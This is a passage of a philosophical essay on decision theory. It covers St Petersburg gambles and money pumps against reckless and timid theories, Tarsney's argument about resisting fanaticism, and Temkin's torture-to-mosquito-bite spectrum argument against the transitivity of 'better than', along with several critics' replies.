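Recklessness has a more serious problem if one gamble can have infinitely many outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble, an old example, has infinite expected winnings. Beckstead and Thomas construct a general version using recklessness alone. Take any sure payoff x0. There is a payoff x1 such that a 1/2 chance of x1 beats x0 for sure, a payoff x2 such that a 1/4 chance of x2 beats x1 for sure, and so on, with the chance halving at each step. For someone who maximises expected years, the series could begin with 1, 3, 13 and 105 years. Let S be the gamble that gives x1 with probability 1/2, x2 with probability 1/4, x3 with probability 1/8, and so on.

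1. S is at least as good as a 1/2^n chance of xn and otherwise nothing, because S can be arranged so that it never turns out worse.
2. That chance of xn is better than x(n−1) for sure, because of how the payoffs were chosen.
3. By transitivity, S is better than x(n−1) for sure.
4. This holds for every n, so S is better than every one of its own possible outcomes.

Very plausibly, a prospect that is better than every possible outcome of another is the better prospect. But then S is better than itself. A reckless theorist has to reject this principle or the dominance principle in step 1, unless they give up transitivity, which step 3 uses. The clash is therefore a fair objection to anyone who became reckless in order to keep transitivity. It doesn't show that recklessness is the mistake, and a critic of transitivity could even count it as further evidence against transitivity.

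The reckless agent can also be exploited. Beckstead and Thomas note that with two independent St Petersburg gambles, the agent would trade the result of one, whatever it was, for the other. One more step turns this into a pump like the one Gustafsson uses against self-regulation. Suppose the person who maximises expected years holds S. The devil offers to go away in return for one day of whatever S yields. If they refuse, he reveals what they have won and offers to replace it with a fresh copy of S, minus two days. Even if they have won 105 years, they accept, because the expected number of years from the fresh copy is infinite. Refusing the first offer therefore gives them the same chances as S, minus two days. Losing one day is better, so they give up a day at the start, although they could have kept all of S by refusing both offers.

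Gustafsson's answer to endless series of offers doesn't help here, because there are only two offers. Bounding utility would help, because then no gamble could have a higher expected utility than all of its outcomes. If gambles like S are possible, money pumps count against unbounded utility after all. Tarsney mentions a theory by Zach Goodsell that consistently allows unbounded utility by giving up an infinite version of Independence, but a consistent theory can still leave people open to exploitation.

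Bounded utility has other problems. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is very close to the limit on utility. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Raising the prize to 10^80 years and lengthening the misery by one second could make this a worse gamble, because the extra years add almost nothing. And if happy lives in other galaxies count towards the limit, the value of creating lives here depends on how many happy lives there are in places nobody can reach. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) adds that combining bounded utility with an additive view of value leads to choosing prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

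Russell shows that recklessness doesn't avoid the trouble with distant galaxies either. The complaint relies on Separability, the principle that adding the same far-off prospect to two options never changes which is better. Let W create 2, 4, 8 or more lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one far away, are better than X here and Y far away. But suppose an extra coin toss links the gambles. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one less than twice as many as W, and on tails X and Y swap. X and Y together then always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W.

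Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against timidity, which depends on transitivity. It starts with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Each step makes the number of lives saved ten times as large unless a fault occurs, which has a 1 per cent chance. If the fault occurs, each step saves one life fewer. Every step looks like an improvement. After 1,000 steps, nobody is saved if the fault occurs, which leaves a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number. A timid theory may have to say that this is no better than the original. An intransitivist can accept that every step is an improvement and still agree that the final gamble is no better than the first.

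### Ignoring small probabilities

Some people avoid recklessness by ignoring probabilities below a threshold instead of limiting utility. This makes them vulnerable to Gustafsson's pump for Independence. Under the weakest form of Independence, if you prefer X to Y, you should not prefer some chance of Y to the same chance of X when what you get otherwise is the same in both cases.

Suppose an agent ignores any chance below one in 1,000. They prefer a one-in-500 chance of a million years to one sure year, because the expected number of years is 2,000. Now suppose they must first win a one-in-ten draw to get either option. The agent still counts the one-in-ten chance of a year but ignores the one-in-5,000 chance of a million years, so their preference reverses.

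The devil can exploit this. The agent holds the one-in-ten chance of a year, and the devil offers to go away if they accept a mild headache this evening. If they refuse and then win the draw, he will offer the one-in-500 chance of a million years in exchange for the year, and they will accept. Before the draw, refusing the headache therefore gives them only a one-in-5,000 chance of a million years, which they treat as worthless. So they accept the headache, although they could have refused it and kept the ticket.

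The same figures work against tail discounting, a more careful way of discounting small probabilities that Beckstead and Thomas consider somewhat more defensible. It sets aside the most extreme outcomes of each prospect, up to a small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. So the pumps work against timid theories that discount small probabilities in these ways, but not against bounded utility, which is also timid.

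### How far a theory can resist fanaticism

In a paper published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in November 2024, Tarsney points out that real choices usually involve a small change to a moderate probability, as when one vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning. Most discussions instead compare a sure thing with a tiny chance of something enormous. Someone who finds it fanatical to give up a sure benefit for that tiny chance should feel the same about giving it up for a tiny increase in the probability of an enormous benefit.

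Neither of the usual timid theories always respects that feeling. Tail discounting makes no difference when a probability rises slightly from 50 per cent. With bounded utility, a sure improvement counts for very little if things are already likely to go extremely well, so a tiny reduction in the chance of a bad outcome can outweigh it.

Tarsney proves that resisting fanaticism in all such cases leads to a circle. Suppose someone would always choose one more year of life for certain over moving a 1-in-1,000 probability from a shorter life to a longer one, however much longer. The length of their life depends on which of 1,000 numbered balls comes out of an urn. At first every ball gives 1,001 years. Each step adds a year to every ball and then takes 1,001 years from a single ball, starting with ball 1 and ending with ball 1,000. The person prefers the result of each step to what came before.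 After 1,000 steps, every ball gives 1,000 years, which is plainly worse than the start.

Anyone who wants to resist fanaticism everywhere therefore needs the circular form of intransitivity, which is the easiest to exploit. Tarsney doesn't entirely dismiss this form, because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores only differences in probability below 10^−15 can avoid any circle with fewer than 10^15 steps. But Tarsney prefers to leave gaps in the ranking and let choices fill them. Whenever the agent chooses one option over another without a prior preference, they rank it at least as high from then on and accept whatever follows by transitivity. In the urn case, an agent who has taken 999 steps must rank the result at least as high as the start. Since they prefer the start to what the last step would give them, they must also prefer what they have now, so they refuse that step.

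This policy prevents sure losses, but someone who already agrees with the devil about every trade can't use it, because they have a preference between each pair of neighbouring tickets. It also doesn't guarantee moderation, since an agent who began with only one preference about the tickets, for D0 over D50,000, could accept the devil's trades all the way to D49,999.

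## Temkin's spectrum from torture to a mosquito bite

Someone who rejects transitivity only to avoid the devil problem may just be dropping the principle they find easiest to give up. Rejecting it would seem less convenient if there were already reason to doubt it, and Temkin's spectrum arguments are the best-known attempt to give one. His main example is about pain and involves no probabilities.

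### Four claims that cannot all be true

In his article *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) asks two questions. The first is whether it is better to suffer a certain pain for a certain time or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. The second compares two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, after which a pill erases the memory and no other effects remain. The other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the life with sixteen bites, however long the lives last. Temkin has put these questions to thousands of people and estimates that over 95 per cent give these answers.

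The usual answers belong to a set of four claims, which Handfield quotes from the book in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. In substance they are:

- **Trade-off.** Any pain, whatever its intensity and length, is better than one that is only a little milder but lasts two (or three, or five) times as long.
- **Finite spectrum.** A finite series of pains leads from torture to the discomfort of a mosquito bite, and each is only a little milder than the one before.
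- **Torture is worse.** The discomfort of a mosquito bite is better than two years of torture, no matter how long the discomfort lasts.
- **Transitivity.** The relation "better than" is transitive.

E1 is two years of torture. E2, E3 and so on are the later pains in the series, each lasting twice as long as the one before, ending with En, the mosquito bite.

1. By Trade-off, E1 is better than E2, E2 is better than E3, and so on down to En.
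2. By Transitivity, E1 is better than E3, so it is better than E4, and eventually it is better than En.
3. But En is better than E1, because torture is worse.
4. Two things cannot each be better than the other, so at least one of the four claims is false.

The series resembles the devil's offers when read backwards, from the mosquito bite to the torture, because each step is an improvement but the final outcome is disastrous.

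Temkin credits Rachels with the first spectrum argument against transitivity, in 1993. For years Temkin took such arguments to show that transitivity is false. He now thinks they show only that we must give up one of several attractive claims. He compares himself to a juggler who lets one ball fall, cannot bear to lose it, and saves it by dropping another. Kraut, in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, likewise stresses that the book never argues for abandoning transitivity. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees that the claims conflict, but says that most of Temkin's examples don't incline him to deny transitivity, though one involving infinity troubles him.

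### Values that depend on the comparison

Temkin also explains how transitivity could fail. On what he calls the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. Each outcome could in principle have a score, and the better of two outcomes would have the higher score. Transitivity follows, because "higher than" is transitive for numbers.

On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. When people compare E1 with E2, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare E1 with En, they stop multiplying, because torture does great damage to a life and a mosquito bite does almost none. If different factors decide different comparisons, "better than" need not be transitive. Kraut imagines a baseball league in which A always beats B through better pitching, B always beats C through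 better batting, and C always beats A through cleverer use of statistics. One could say that each team is better than the one it beats.

Some critics think the meaning of "better" rules out intransitivity. If "better" means "has more goodness", and a thing's goodness is a fact about that thing alone, then "better than" is transitive for the same reason as "taller than". According to Temkin, John Broome holds that "better than" is transitive because of what it means. Temkin accepts that people can use the word that way, but he is interested in another sense, in which A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing them. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what goodness is like, and a definition cannot settle it.

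This is a good answer, since the argument from meaning assumes the Internal Aspects View. But Temkin and Rachels reply to money pumps that a rational person need not always choose what is better, or even prefer it. That is harder to maintain if "better" already means that there is most reason to rank one thing above another.

Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the comparative view gives intransitivity very little support. He illustrates this with two invented relations. One person is "more fleepish" than another if they are at least two inches taller. This relation is transitive even though nobody has a fleepishness score, so a lack of scores is not enough to make a relation intransitive. One person is "more ertnog" than another if they are at least two inches taller or, when the heights are closer than that, if they are heavier. This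 relation is intransitive. Suppose three people's heights go up by an inch at a time while their weights go down. The shortest is more ertnog than the middle one, and the middle one is more ertnog than the tallest, because in each case the heavier person is only an inch shorter. But the tallest is more ertnog than the shortest because they are two inches taller.

The factor-of-ten ranking of the devil's tickets has the same structure as "more ertnog". It ranks tickets by prize when their chances are close, and by chance when they are far apart. So a circular ranking of the tickets is coherent. But the Essentially Comparative View doesn't show that betterness works like "more ertnog" rather than "more fleepish".

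The view might instead mean that an outcome's value depends on the whole set of available options. Handfield replies that the ranking can then be transitive for every fixed set, and that Temkin's examples show only that rankings from different sets are inconsistent with each other. Anyone alarmed by that should also worry about the more basic principle that two things can't each be better than the other. In Temkin's population cases, A might be better than B when those are the only options, and B better than A when a third population is also possible. Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Horta*, insists that the principle holds within a single context, and transitivity may hold within a single context too.

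### Whether comparative value stops the pump

If an outcome's value depends on what it is compared with, an agent might hope to escape the upfront money pump by copying the reluctant mountaineer and treating D0 as a different outcome whenever the alternatives change.

Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, uses this approach to defend transitivity in cases with many people. Suppose it is better to save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment than to save one from death, and better to save billions from a very slight impairment than to save the 10,000, but better to save the one than the billions. These judgments no longer form a cycle if curing the slight impairment while someone is left to die is a different outcome from curing it when nobody is dying. Curing it when nobody is dying then ranks highest, and curing it while someone is left to die ranks lowest.

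Temkin responds that transitivity then "fails to apply" to the options as people ordinarily describe them, and that it loses much of its usefulness. Someone choosing among seven cars can normally compare two at a time and discard the worse one, but this is safe only if a car's value doesn't depend on which cars it is compared with. Voorhoeve thinks the loss is small, because he takes the main point of transitivity to be guaranteeing that at least one option is not worse than any other.

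As in the mountaineer's case, Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. The outcomes in Voorhoeve's example may meet this condition, because leaving someone to die in order to cure trivial complaints is arguably disrespectful to that person. The tickets involve nobody else, so this reason for distinguishing outcomes doesn't apply to them.

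An agent could still care about one feature of the menu, which is whether a sure year is available. Suppose that when D0 is available, they rank every ticket with less than a one-in-ten chance below it, and that otherwise they always prefer the higher-numbered ticket. This agent survives the upfront pump described earlier. They hold D0 throughout, so they refuse everything from D50,000 down to D2,302, accept D2,301 and pay no fee. But the devil can rearrange the offers:

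1. The agent holds D2,301 and may keep it, along with a mild headache, and hear no more offers.
2. If they refuse, the devil offers D0 in exchange for D2,301.
3. If they refuse again, he withdraws D0 and offers D2,302 in exchange for D2,301.

At the last offer, D0 is no longer available, so the agent would take D2,302. At the second offer, D0 is still available and D2,302 looks reckless beside it, so they would take D0. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave them with D0. They prefer D2,301 with a headache to D0, so they accept the headache at the start, although they could have had D2,301 without it by refusing all three offers.

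To deny that this is exploitation, they would have to say that D2,301 becomes a different outcome once they have missed an offer of a sure year. By Gustafsson's test, that works only if a missed offer is worth caring about for its own sake. Comparative value therefore protects the intransitivist only if it divides outcomes so finely that the intransitivity disappears.

### Doubts about the judgements

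Perhaps people misjudge the pains. When two options are alike in one respect, people tend to give that respect too little weight and focus on whatever differs. Voorhoeve uses this psychological finding to explain both of the usual answers. Neighbouring pains have nearly the same intensity, so people focus on duration. Torture and a mosquito bite differ so much in intensity that people give duration too little weight.

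In a reply that Voorhoeve quotes, Temkin asks whether Voorhoeve would really choose a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two. Voorhoeve answers that a series with such small steps would end in a mild pain that lasts longer than the age of the universe. A series that fits into roughly a human lifetime needs bigger steps, and then it is less obvious that every step makes things worse. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough, since seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one. The choice would then be between one year of torture and 128 years of a mosquito bite. But Temkin gives no reason to think that pain can be divided like height.

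Temkin's figure of 95 per cent also calls for caution, because it is his own estimate from lecture audiences. The only relevant study Voorhoeve knew of concerned trade-offs between different people, and it found that only a minority accepted both kinds of judgement. This evidence weakens the case against transitivity but does not show which judgement is mistaken.

Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* rejects Trade-off. The claim that torture is worse than a mosquito bite concerns a single, very stark comparison, while Trade-off makes a claim about every pair of neighbours in the series. Handfield imagines someone who cannot rank years of bad flu against a longer period of migraine, and who remains undecided when one of them comes with a small bonus. If at least two pairs of neighbours cannot be ranked in this way, betterness can be transitive and torture can still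 be worse than the bite. One such pair would not be enough, because transitivity would then rank it through the other comparisons, including the one between torture and the bite.

Such a person can follow the rule of keeping what they have unless the alternative is definitely better. Gustafsson also has a pump against gaps, but its premises are easier to doubt than those of the pump against circles. Handfield admits that he cannot say where the gaps are, but points out that Temkin cannot say where transitivity fails either.

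Handfield reports that Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash appeal to vagueness. They suggest that Trade-off fails where the series crosses from awful pain to pain that is not awful. "Awful" has no sharp boundary, so Trade-off seems true at every step. Temkin and Handfield both doubt this explanation, because one of two borderline pains could still be definitely worse than the other.

Many readers suspect that the argument is a version of the puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes a man bald. Temkin devotes a chapter of his book to this objection, and Kraut thinks Temkin answers it completely there. One might solve the puzzle by accepting that a single hair can make the difference between bald and not bald, but that would be no reason to think that doubling the length of a pain fails to outweigh a slight drop in its intensity.

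### Costs that go beyond transitivity

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues that something worse follows if the usual judgements are all correct and transitivity is false. He describes a series of lives that mix pleasure and pain. The first has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Each step halves the length of the pleasure and makes it slightly more intense, while doubling the length of the pain and making it slightly milder. The last has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

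The reasoning behind Trade-off implies that each life is worse than the one before. The reasoning that makes torture worse than any number of mosquito bites implies that the first life is bad and the last is good. But anything worse than a bad life is surely bad, so the second life is bad, and so is the third, and so on to the last, which was supposed to be good. The argument doesn't use transitivity or compare the first life with the last, so saying that those two are tied or that there is a gap between them doesn't help.

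As a possible way out, Temkin imagines adding more and more hair to a head while its bald patch slowly grows. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the last is bald, so perhaps a head can be hairier than a hairy head without being hairy. Likewise, a life might be worse than a bad life without being bad. Nebel finds this very hard to believe, since whatever makes one head hairier than another should also count towards its being hairy. He adds that, given Temkin's own link between betterness and reasons, this would mean it could be true that you ought to want one thing and ought to prefer a second to it, yet false that you ought to want the second.

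The same problem arises for the tickets. Suppose every ticket comes with an hour of severe pain this evening, whether or not it wins. D0 is still well worth having, because a year of life is worth an hour of pain. Every trade is still an improvement. But D50,000 guarantees an hour of pain and gives almost no chance of surviving the night, so unless one is reckless, it is worse than having no ticket. Intransitivists must say that somewhere in the sequence, a ticket worth having is worse than the next one, which is not worth having. They could answer that "worth having" only means "better than no ticket", so this is just another failure of transitivity. Even so, the dying person would accept one ticket and gladly trade it for the next, but would refuse that second ticket if the devil offered it on its own.

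Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, gives a related argument that doesn't use transitivity either. Trade-off is attractive because it seems wrong for a slight difference in intensity to outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer argues that this should also hold when we compare two similar pains with a third. If some length of one pain is worse than two years of torture, then some length of a slightly milder pain should be too. Since three years of torture are worse than two, applying this principle repeatedly down the series implies that enough years of a very mild pain, such as that of a hangnail, are worse than two years of torture.

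A defender of Temkin could say that Pummer's principle is plausible only to people who already believe in transitivity. Transitivity does support the principle, but Pummer replies that it covers only special cases, where one pain is slightly milder and much longer than another. He says its appeal comes from treating similar cases alike, and concludes that the pain spectrum gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

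Pummer's argument is especially awkward for someone who rejects timidity. Suppose that no prize, however large, could make a chance of one in 10^21 better than D0. If we lower the probability from certainty in steps of 0.1 per cent, we eventually reach the first probability at which no prize beats D0. One step earlier, some prize does. So no increase in the prize can make up for that slight drop in probability, at least when the rival is D0. The intransitivist avoids saying this when neighbouring tickets are compared with each other, but has to say it when they are compared with a sure year.

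### From pains to tickets

In both series, each step combines a slight loss in one respect with a large gain in another, and the losses add up to something that seems decisive. Voorhoeve's psychological explanation fits both series. Neighbouring tickets have almost the same chance of winning, so people focus on the prize when comparing them, but they focus on the chance when comparing D0 with D50,000. Voorhoeve also suspects that intuitions about extremely small probabilities are very unreliable, which casts doubt on the judgement that D50,000 is no better than D0.

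The main difference, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, is that probability has a well-understood numerical structure with no natural boundary between high and low, while the structure of well-being is less well understood. This makes it harder to save transitivity by appealing to a vague boundary. "Awful" might mark a real change in how much a pain matters, but nothing comparable happens when a chance of survival falls from 10.004 to 9.994 per cent. The vagueness of a phrase such as "a decent chance" can make it hard to locate the point where a trade stops being worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why there should be such a point. Incomparability doesn't help either, because if neighbouring tickets remain incomparable however large the prize, that is a form of timidity.

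In this respect the tickets are a better case for intransitivity than the pains, since it is harder to find fault with any single step. But the same feature weakens the case for denying that D50,000 is better than D0. People deny that any number of mosquito bites could be as bad as torture because the two seem to differ in kind. Temkin supports this with other examples, such as that no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could justify an innocent person's years of agony. D0 and D50,000, however, both offer years of happy life and differ only in how many and how likely. Someone who multiplies years by probability has a simple reason to rank D50,000 above D0, and the lollipop example is no objection to that ranking.

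The pain example still gives the intransitivist some help, because if Temkin's first three claims are true, betterness is not always transitive, and nobody can dismiss an intransitive ranking of the tickets just for being intransitive. But betterness might still be transitive for different chances of the same good, even if it isn't for pains of different kinds. To show that it isn't transitive for chances either, the intransitivist has to rely on the judgements about the tickets themselves, which produced the paradox.
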